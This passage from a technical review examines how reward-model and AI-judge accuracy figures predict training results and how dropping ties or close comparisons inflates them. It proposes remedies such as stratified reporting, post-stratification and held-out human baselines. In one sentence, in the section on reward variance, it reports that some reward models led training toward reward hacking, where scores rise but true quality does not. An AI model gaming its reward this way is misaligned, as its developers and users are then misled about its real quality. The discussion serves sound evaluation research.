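Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their performance on these tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to differences in style, also found that higher scores were associated with larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

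For 17 of their reward models, Malik and colleagues also give scores on the old RewardBench. These allow a rough comparison of an easier and a harder benchmark:

| Reward models included | Correlation of RewardBench with best-of-16 results | Correlation of RewardBench 2 with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Without the three weakest | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The three weakest reward models include some that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels. Either benchmark can identify such models, but the harder one seems better at ranking competent ones. This fits the earlier point that very easy items reveal little about good test takers. But with only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.43 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance, and the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and scoring.

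The researchers chose a fairly weak language model to write the 16 answers because the stronger ones they tried gave too many correct answers, which left the reward models with little to distinguish. The correlation of 0.87 therefore comes from answers that differ widely in quality. It may be lower for a developer whose language model already gives good answers most of the time.

#### Results in reinforcement learning

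The same benchmark was a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used the 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B, with the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks:

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Language model's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
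| Same model family and similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but with low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model or training prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

Benchmark scores for the nine reward models in the first row spanned 19 points, but this made almost no difference to how well the trained language models performed. The correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The language model trained with the highest-scoring of all 17 reward models averaged only 54.5, because that reward model started from a different model than the language model did.

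These results support using accuracy to rule out bad reward models, but not to choose the best one for PPO. They don't show that close comparisons would have been a better guide. The other benchmarks that Malik and colleagues checked, including one built from human votes, had the same problem.

### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

Accuracy depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart. The paper measures this spread with reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores across the answers a language model is likely to give to a prompt.

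Suppose one reward model gives three answers scores of −1, 0 and 1, and another gives them −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Both have the same accuracy and would make the same choice in best-of-N sampling. But the second model's scores have 1/10,000 of the variance, so the language model gets a much weaker signal about which answers to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so the minimum is about 22 times longer for the second model. Multiplying its scores by 100 would fix this example, but rescaling isn't a general solution, because a reward model may score most answers far apart and give nearly equal scores to the ones the language model actually produces.

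To test the theory, they used an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the language model's own answers and some between other models' answers. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy but very low variance. The table shows four of the six:

| Measure | Trained on the language model's own answers | Trained on an equal mixture | Trained on other models' answers | Perfect accuracy, low variance |
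|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | 63.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.555 | 0.314 | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlations are due in large part to the perfectly accurate model, which was artificial, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, 0.94.

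The middle columns of the table are more relevant to ordinary benchmarks. On other models' answers, the reward model trained on those answers scores 13 points higher than the one trained on the language model's own answers, so a developer who tested on them would choose it. On the language model's own answers, which are the ones that matter in training, it scores 7 points lower. Razin and colleagues found that training with reward models that showed this pattern gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking, where the reward model's scores rise but true quality doesn't. This is strong evidence that accuracy on one set of comparisons may not carry over to another. But the two sets contain answers from different sources, so the closeness of the comparisons may not be the reason.

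Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best of the N responses. That may explain why RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-N results much better than PPO results.

#### Errors that do little harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the harm an error does in reinforcement learning depends not only on the size of the gap, but also on how likely the language model is to give each answer and how the answers compare with its average.

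Suppose a language model's answers have an average quality of 0.5, and a reward model wrongly scores an answer worth 0.1 above one worth 0.4. The gap in quality is fairly large, but the error will usually do little harm if both scores are below average, because training then makes both answers less likely. Errors on answers that the language model rarely gives also have little effect. An undeservedly low score can even help if it goes to a common but mediocre answer, because the language model would otherwise keep moving towards that answer, which can slow training.

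An error on a clear comparison can therefore be harmless, which weakens the case for weighting errors by the gap alone. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that account for how harmful errors are. These usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the language model's performance after RLHF, although some correlations were weak.

Other studies have also found that reward model accuracy does not always predict how well the trained model performs. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that language models did best with moderately accurate reward models. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on simulated movement tasks, it improved the trained controllers even though most of its gains in reward model accuracy were within the margin of error. They suspect that ResponseRank learned more useful distances between scores.

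### Tests that vary the difficulty

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) comes closest to testing the effect of difficulty itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same starting point, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the source of true preferences and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured the copy's accuracy and how much worse a language model did when optimised for the copy instead of the original.

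Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The ten reward models differed mainly in how much label noise they had learned from. Commercial reward models also differ in their data and starting models, so accuracy would probably predict their results less well.

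The researchers next kept the prompts but changed the test answers. When they used only answers from the language model they were optimising, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose slightly to 0.65 for PPO. This weakens the argument that a test must use the language model's own answers, at least for reward models that differ mainly in noise.

The quality of the test answers mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt and drew the better and worse answers in each test pair from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-N better when the pairs contrasted middling answers with poor ones, and the outcome of PPO better when they contrasted very good answers with middling ones. The researchers think this is because PPO changes the language model more and leads it to produce better answers, so the reward model has to judge high-quality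 answers correctly. Test pairs with the same gap can therefore differ in usefulness, depending on the quality of the answers and the training method.

They also compared RewardBench's ordinary chat category with its harder one. Accuracy on the harder category better predicted results even on ordinary chat prompts, with correlations of 0.68 versus 0.53 for best-of-N and 0.50 versus 0.35 for PPO, though the margins for PPO overlap. This result counts against relying on easy comparisons, but the two categories differ in their prompts as well as their difficulty.

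Recent robotics studies show the same drop in accuracy on harder comparisons. In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026), three reward models agreed with people's preferences on 72% to 77% of comparisons for simple pick-and-place tasks, but on only 52% to 62% for tool-use tasks. Those accuracies don't show which reward model would train the best robot.

*Event2Reward* (2026) does report training results. One version of its model could tell successful attempts from failed ones about 96% of the time, but robots trained with it averaged 19.4% on the study's performance measure, compared with 36.7% for another version. The 96% accuracy was not for the output used in training, because the training rewards came from a separate part of the model that estimated progress at each moment. This result is a useful warning about choosing what to measure, but weak evidence about clear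 and close comparisons.

### An experiment to separate difficulty from other causes

None of these studies changes only how close the test comparisons are. RewardBench 2 changes the prompts and the number of answers, Razin and colleagues change the source of the answers, and Wen and colleagues change the quality of the answers along with the gap between them. Studies of training data, such as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, vary what a model learns from, so they can't show which test comparisons predict a better trained model.

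A decisive experiment would start with answers from the language model the developers intend to train. People would vote for the better answer in each of many pairs, and researchers would sort the pairs by these votes into clear, middling and close groups. Each group would have the same mix of prompts, answer lengths and average quality. New annotators would then label the pairs for the test, so that the votes used for sorting were not reused. If 65% of people preferred one answer in a pair, about 30 votes on that pair would identify the favoured answer 95% of the time.

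The researchers would measure each reward model's accuracy in every group, then train a copy of the language model with each reward model and have users compare the results. They would need to repeat the training with several random seeds and test best-of-N sampling separately. All the reward models should be good enough for practical use, because a few terrible ones can create a high correlation on any test.

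A study would mainly need to test whether accuracy on close comparisons helps predict the trained model's quality once accuracy on clear ones is known. With about 30 reward models, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, the correlation that remains after accounting for accuracy on clear comparisons. If close comparisons didn't improve the prediction, developers could safely use clear ones to choose between reward models, though the accuracy figures would still overstate accuracy on the whole pool. If they did improve it, testing only on clear comparisons could lead developers to choose the wrong reward model.

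## How to report agreement and accuracy without the inflation

Developers can correct most inflated figures if they keep the comparisons they reject and each annotator's vote. Without those records, they can only estimate how far off a figure might be.

### Publish the number removed at each step

The easiest remedy is for developers to tabulate the number of comparisons before and after each step and state the rule for every exclusion, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does. If a share k of the comparisons remains and accuracy on them is A, readers can work out that accuracy on the whole pool must lie between kA and kA + (1 − k).

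These limits sometimes show that an exclusion hardly matters. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that build 3D scenes, compared automated judges with the majority of three human reviewers on 150 pairs. It left out three pairs on which one reviewer chose A, one chose B and one called a tie. The best judge matched the majority on 122 of the remaining 147 pairs, or 83.0%. Its accuracy would be 81.3% if the three excluded pairs all counted as wrong and 83.3% if they all counted as right.

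*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model on 291 of 673 decisive judgements, and the limits are 31% and 88%. Readers can use counts to work out the largest effect a selection step could have had, but not its actual effect. Counts also leave out any selection made before the first count, such as the choice of which AI systems to compare.

### Keep the ties

Ties are more common when two models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed pairs of language models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes per pair. The median share of ties was 11.4% across all these pairs, but 21.1% among pairs with a win rate within ten percentage points of 50%.

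Counting each tie as half a vote for each side brings the win rate closer to 50%. If one model wins 60% of decisive votes and 20% of all votes are ties, its win rate falls to 58%. The lead over 50% shrinks by a fifth, and the number of votes needed to detect it grows by more than half. Lee found a similar change among the closer contests, where the number rose from 186 to 300. Lee calls estimates that leave out ties a best case.

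Developers who keep ties need a rule for scoring a reward model on them. The simplest is to give half credit for each tie. In *ReFigBench*, 2,990 of 4,270 human judgements were decisive, and the automated judge matched 72.4% of those. With half credit for the other 1,280, its score would be 65.7%. Developers can also count a small difference between the model's scores as a tie, as *ReFigBench* does for differences of less than two points. They should fix that cut-off before they see the test results, because otherwise they could choose the one that gives the highest agreement.

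A tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the annotator can't tell. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting people mark every option they consider reasonable. In the paper's test, five language models rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for more than one reasonable rating. However, marking every reasonable option takes annotators longer and doesn't show which of two acceptable answers they prefer.

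### Report each stratum separately

A stratum is a group of comparisons with a similar level of human agreement or preference strength. Elangovan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers report automated judges' results for each level of human agreement, and later work builds on theirs. Their full results for the sentence pairs described earlier show what an overall figure can hide:

| Human labels matching the majority | Share of pairs | Alpha among people | Alpha between the model and the human majority |
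|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to do as well as people. Its alpha is lower than theirs where people are unanimous and higher where they disagree, but neither difference is a fair comparison, because the same human labels determine both the strata and the alpha among people. The drop in the model's own alpha, from 0.83 to 0.37, is more informative.

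Strata can also show where models differ. *BlenderWorld* reports results separately for pairs with very similar average scores. Its percentages imply 70 such pairs if the subset was the same for all three judges:

| Automated judge | All 147 pairs | 70 pairs with similar scores | Other 77 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 83.0% | 68.6% | 96% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 77.6% | 58.6% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.9% | 55.7% | 96% |

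A test that left out the 70 similar pairs would have ranked the three judges about equal.

Small strata can give odd results. Elangovan and colleagues examined 26 MT-Bench comparisons of the same two chatbots in which people unanimously picked a winner or called a tie. GPT-4 matched them in 85% of these cases, but alpha was −0.05 because people preferred the same chatbot 92% of the time. A report should therefore give each stratum's number of comparisons and raw agreement beside any chance-corrected figure. The clearest stratum may also contain little of the data. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

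### Show accuracy against the share kept

A developer who uses a reward model only when its confidence is high can report coverage, the share of comparisons on which the model is used. The developer sorts the comparisons by the gap between the model's two scores, then plots accuracy at each level of coverage. In the three-group example, if this sorting put the groups in order from highest to lowest accuracy, accuracy would be 0.91 at a third of the pool, 0.78 at two thirds and 0.69 at full coverage.

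*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) studies models that decline to answer some questions. It compares methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered, because accuracy on the answered questions alone doesn't account for those the model skipped. For example, 85% accuracy on half the comparisons may be better or worse than 80% on three quarters of them.

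Developers can also choose a cut-off that limits the error rate. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes an automated judge that gives a verdict only above a chosen level of confidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a similar approach:

1. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, so the method treats the judge as unsure.
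2. On a set of comparisons with human labels, the method finds the loosest cut-off at which the number of errors is at most the target rate times the number of verdicts, minus one. With a target of 10%, 200 verdicts may include 19 errors.
3. On new comparisons, the judge gives a verdict only if it meets that cut-off.

With a 10% target, the actual error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Meeting the target is guaranteed only if the new comparisons come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues also excluded ties, so the error rate doesn't cover pairs on which people have no preference.

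The target applies to the average over all verdicts, so a judge could meet it while doing no better than chance on close comparisons. For example, a judge that makes 9 errors on 180 clear comparisons and 10 errors on 20 close ones still meets the limit of 19 errors in 200.

### Weight strata by how common they are in use

If a test contains too many clear comparisons, developers can give each stratum the weight it has in real use. Survey researchers call this post-stratification:

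weighted figure = sum over strata of (share in use × figure for the stratum)

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used this method to correct for difficulty. It rewrote test questions in different writing styles, but the rewriting succeeded more often for some questions than for others, which could have left too many easy ones. It sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well all the tested models did on them, then restored each group to its original share of the test set.

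Suppose developers have a test set with the mix in the second column below, but expect the mix in the third column when they use the reward model:

| Group | Share of test | Share in use | Weight per comparison | Agreement rate | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| Close | 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.505 | 0.510 |

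Weighting lowers every overall figure:

| Figure | Test mix | Mix in use |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Human ceiling | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The weighted figures are less precise, because half of each one depends on a tenth of the test set. With 1,000 test comparisons, the margin of error for accuracy grows from about 2.5 points to 5.2. If developers had dropped the whole close group, weighting could not correct for its absence.

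*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes that post-stratification requires researchers to know the makeup of the target population and assumes that the sampled items in each stratum represent the unsampled ones. Both conditions are hard to meet here. Developers usually learn how close a comparison is only after people vote on it, so to learn the makeup of real use they need votes on a random sample of pairs from it. Screening can also make the comparisons within a stratum unrepresentative, for instance by removing the subtler ones. Thorndike's correction for range restriction also requires knowledge of the unselected pool, but unlike post-stratification it assumes a linear relationship.

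*Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) applies the method to online experiments. It fixes the boundaries between strata before the analysis, rejects results if any stratum has fewer than 50 users, and shows the raw figure beside the weighted one. It advises against weighting when the experiment is about a small group of users, because the weights would reduce that group's influence on the result. For the same reason, rare comparisons with serious consequences, such as contested safety requests, deserve a separate figure.

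### Compare the model with a held-out human

Many papers claim that a model judges as well as a person. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He and colleagues tested such claims on three software engineering benchmarks, using a leading automated judge from each original study:

| Items that people rated | Number | Ratings per item | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
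| Commit messages, which describe code changes | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

They split each benchmark into items with high, partial and low human agreement. In each group, they calculated the "raw gap" that earlier studies had used, with agreement measured by alpha:

raw gap = agreement among people − agreement between the model and the median human rating

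A negative gap favours the model. But this comparison gives the model an easier target, because the median of several ratings varies less than one person's rating. Their "matched gap" gives people a similar target by holding out each rater in turn:

matched gap = agreement between a held-out person and the median of the others − agreement between the model and the median

The choice of baseline made a large difference for the 200 commit messages with the most contested explanations of why the code had changed. Alpha was 0.40 among people and 0.63 between GPT-4 and the median, which gave GPT-4 an apparent lead of 0.24 (calculated before rounding). A held-out person reached 0.57, and against that baseline the lead fell to 0.06 and was not significant. For code readability, the model's raw lead of 0.05 became a deficit of 0.12, which was also not significant.

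The same correction works for reward models. Suppose three annotators vote on comparisons in the middling group, where 75% of people favour one answer. A reward model that picks that answer 80% of the time will match the majority of the three votes 71% of the time. A fourth person would match the majority 67% of the time, so the reward model leads by about three points. Comparing its 71% with the 62.5% rate at which two people agree would inflate that lead to about eight points.

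#### Why contested items are no cure

The matched gap doesn't correct for using the same ratings to select items and to measure agreement. Suppose three people rate a code summary 1, 3 and 5. Compared with the median of the other two ratings, the people who gave 1 and 5 are each three points away and the person who gave 3 matches exactly, so the average distance is two points. A model that rates everything 3 matches the overall median exactly, even if it hasn't read the summary.

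He and colleagues used two controls to check for this effect. In one, on the commit messages, three of the six raters chose the contested items and the other three supplied the human baseline. GPT-4's lead on the "why" ratings was only 0.03 when averaged over all 20 ways to divide the raters. This control avoids using the same ratings for both steps, but it leaves fewer ratings for each and can't detect a bias that both groups of raters share.

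Each code summary had only three ratings, too few to divide in this way, so the second control put each human rater in the model's place. The human in that role led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Its apparent lead of 0.43 is therefore not evidence of better judgement.

Developers therefore can't fix an inflated figure by reporting only contested comparisons. Across all items, people agreed with one another more than with the automated judge on all nine measures, and the differences in alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.31. Only the difference for readability could easily be due to chance. Three newer language models and two systems that combine several AI agents brought no consistent improvement.

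The held-out comparison is less reliable with few raters. It also compares the model with the median of all the raters, but each person with the median of only the other raters. When He and colleagues removed this discrepancy on the contested commit messages, GPT-4's lead of 0.06 became a deficit of 0.04. Both differences were within the margin of error.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

For readers who want one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It equals 0 for a scorer that ignores the item and picks ratings at random, in proportion to how often people use them. It equals 1 for a model that is as close to individual people as they are to one another. For each item, HCA uses the average distance between two people's ratings, between the model's rating and people's, and between a random rating and people's:

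weight = random distance − human distance, or 0 if this is negative

HCA = sum of weight × (random distance − model distance) / sum of weight × (random distance − human distance)

In the paper's example, three people rate each of three items from 1 to 5, and the random scorer uses all five ratings equally often:

| Human ratings | Human distance | Random distance | Weight | Model's rating | Model distance |
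|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not used |

HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. The unanimous item makes up 90% of the denominator, and the polarised item has no effect.

HCA therefore favours models that do well where people agree. For the "why" ratings, the most contested half of the commit messages received 17% of the weight, while the unanimous fifth received 44%. Across the nine measures, between 4% and 34% of items received no weight.

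This weighting protects HCA from the inflation that comes from leaving out close comparisons. If developers had enough votes to estimate the weights well, HCA in the three-group example would be 1.02 with or without the close group, because that group has less than 1% of the weight. But for the same reason, someone who wants to know how a reward model handles close or contested comparisons will learn almost nothing from HCA.

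With few votes, HCA can also make people look too consistent. Suppose three annotators choose between two answers by flipping coins. All three will match on a quarter of the comparisons, and only those comparisons will receive any weight. The human reference will still be 1, even though a fourth person flipping a coin will average 0. He and colleagues also report the average weight divided by the average human distance, which shows how far apart the random and human references are. This ratio would be only 0.25 for the coin flips, compared with 0.74 to 2.30 for the code summaries, so readers would have some warning. The researchers recommend reporting HCA beside the results for each stratum.

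### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Leaving out one annotator at a time can also help developers decide whether a model should replace an annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each annotator in turn and tests whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. It recommends using the model if the model wins against at least half of the annotators, after allowing for its lower cost.

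That test needs the same annotators to label every item, which is rare in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, replaces one label with the model's, and recalculates alpha. By default, with three labels per item, the model passes if we can be confident that disagreement rises by less than 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so alpha with the model included must be above 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

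Across 201 combinations of models and datasets, 35% passed the test with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each model. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha among people is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators agree too little for a model to match them. If developers run the test only on clear comparisons, a pass doesn't show whether the model can replace people on the rest.

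Higher agreement than people achieve isn't always better. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 language models with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Four models agreed with the experts unusually well by the study's standard. The researchers suggest this could mean that the models are more reliable or that they oversimplify complex cases.

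### Whose votes set the standard

These remedies all use the annotators' own votes as the standard, so they don't show whether the annotators represent the people whom the trained model will affect. If nearly every annotator comes from one country, developers can publish every count, keep every tie and weight every stratum correctly and still learn little about people elsewhere.

A model can pass a held-out test while failing a minority of the annotator pool. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer one kind of answer and 20% always prefer the other. Two random annotators agree 68% of the time, but a model that always sides with the majority agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time. Replacing one of three annotators with the model raises average agreement from 68% to 76%, although the model never agrees with the minority.

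Omar and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest running the test separately within each group of annotators. Developers would need to know which group each annotator belongs to and collect at least three votes per comparison from each group. Even then, they could test only the groups they had thought to recruit.

### Which metrics selection raises

Even when nobody drops a comparison, unbalanced labels can lower kappa and combining votes can raise a score. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, but they gave 86% of answers the same label, which implies a kappa of about 0.35 to 0.4. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's predictions of how safe streets look had a correlation of 0.125 with single ratings and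 0.262 with the average of about seven ratings per image. The limit that noisy ratings put on the correlation also rises with the number of ratings, and the model reached about 35% of that limit.

The table shows how selection by clarity affects each metric and what developers should report with it:

| Metric | Does selection by clarity raise it? | Why | What it can support | What to report beside it |
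|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Yes | The average loses the comparisons that divide people | How consistently these annotators judge the comparisons kept | Counts at each step, and agreement among new annotators |
| Kappa | Usually, but it can fall if one label dominates | Easy comparisons produce more agreement but no more guessing | Agreement beyond chance on a similar mix | Raw agreement and the share of each label |
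| Agreement without ties | Yes | Ties are most common in close comparisons | Whether people who pick a side pick the same one | The share of ties, and agreement with ties included |
| Accuracy on strong preferences | Yes | Large gaps are usually easier for the model too | How well the model detects clear differences | Accuracy and counts at every preference strength |
| Accuracy against a majority label | Usually | Large majorities tend to mark easier comparisons and more reliable labels | How often the model picks the more popular answer | Accuracy on single votes, and how the votes split |
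| Accuracy as a share of the human ceiling | Often slightly, but it can fall | Accuracy and the ceiling both rise, by different amounts | How much room for improvement remains on this test | Raw accuracy, the ceiling and the number of votes per comparison |
| Benchmark rank | It can go up or down | Models gain by different amounts | Ruling out weak models | Accuracy by stratum, with margins of error |
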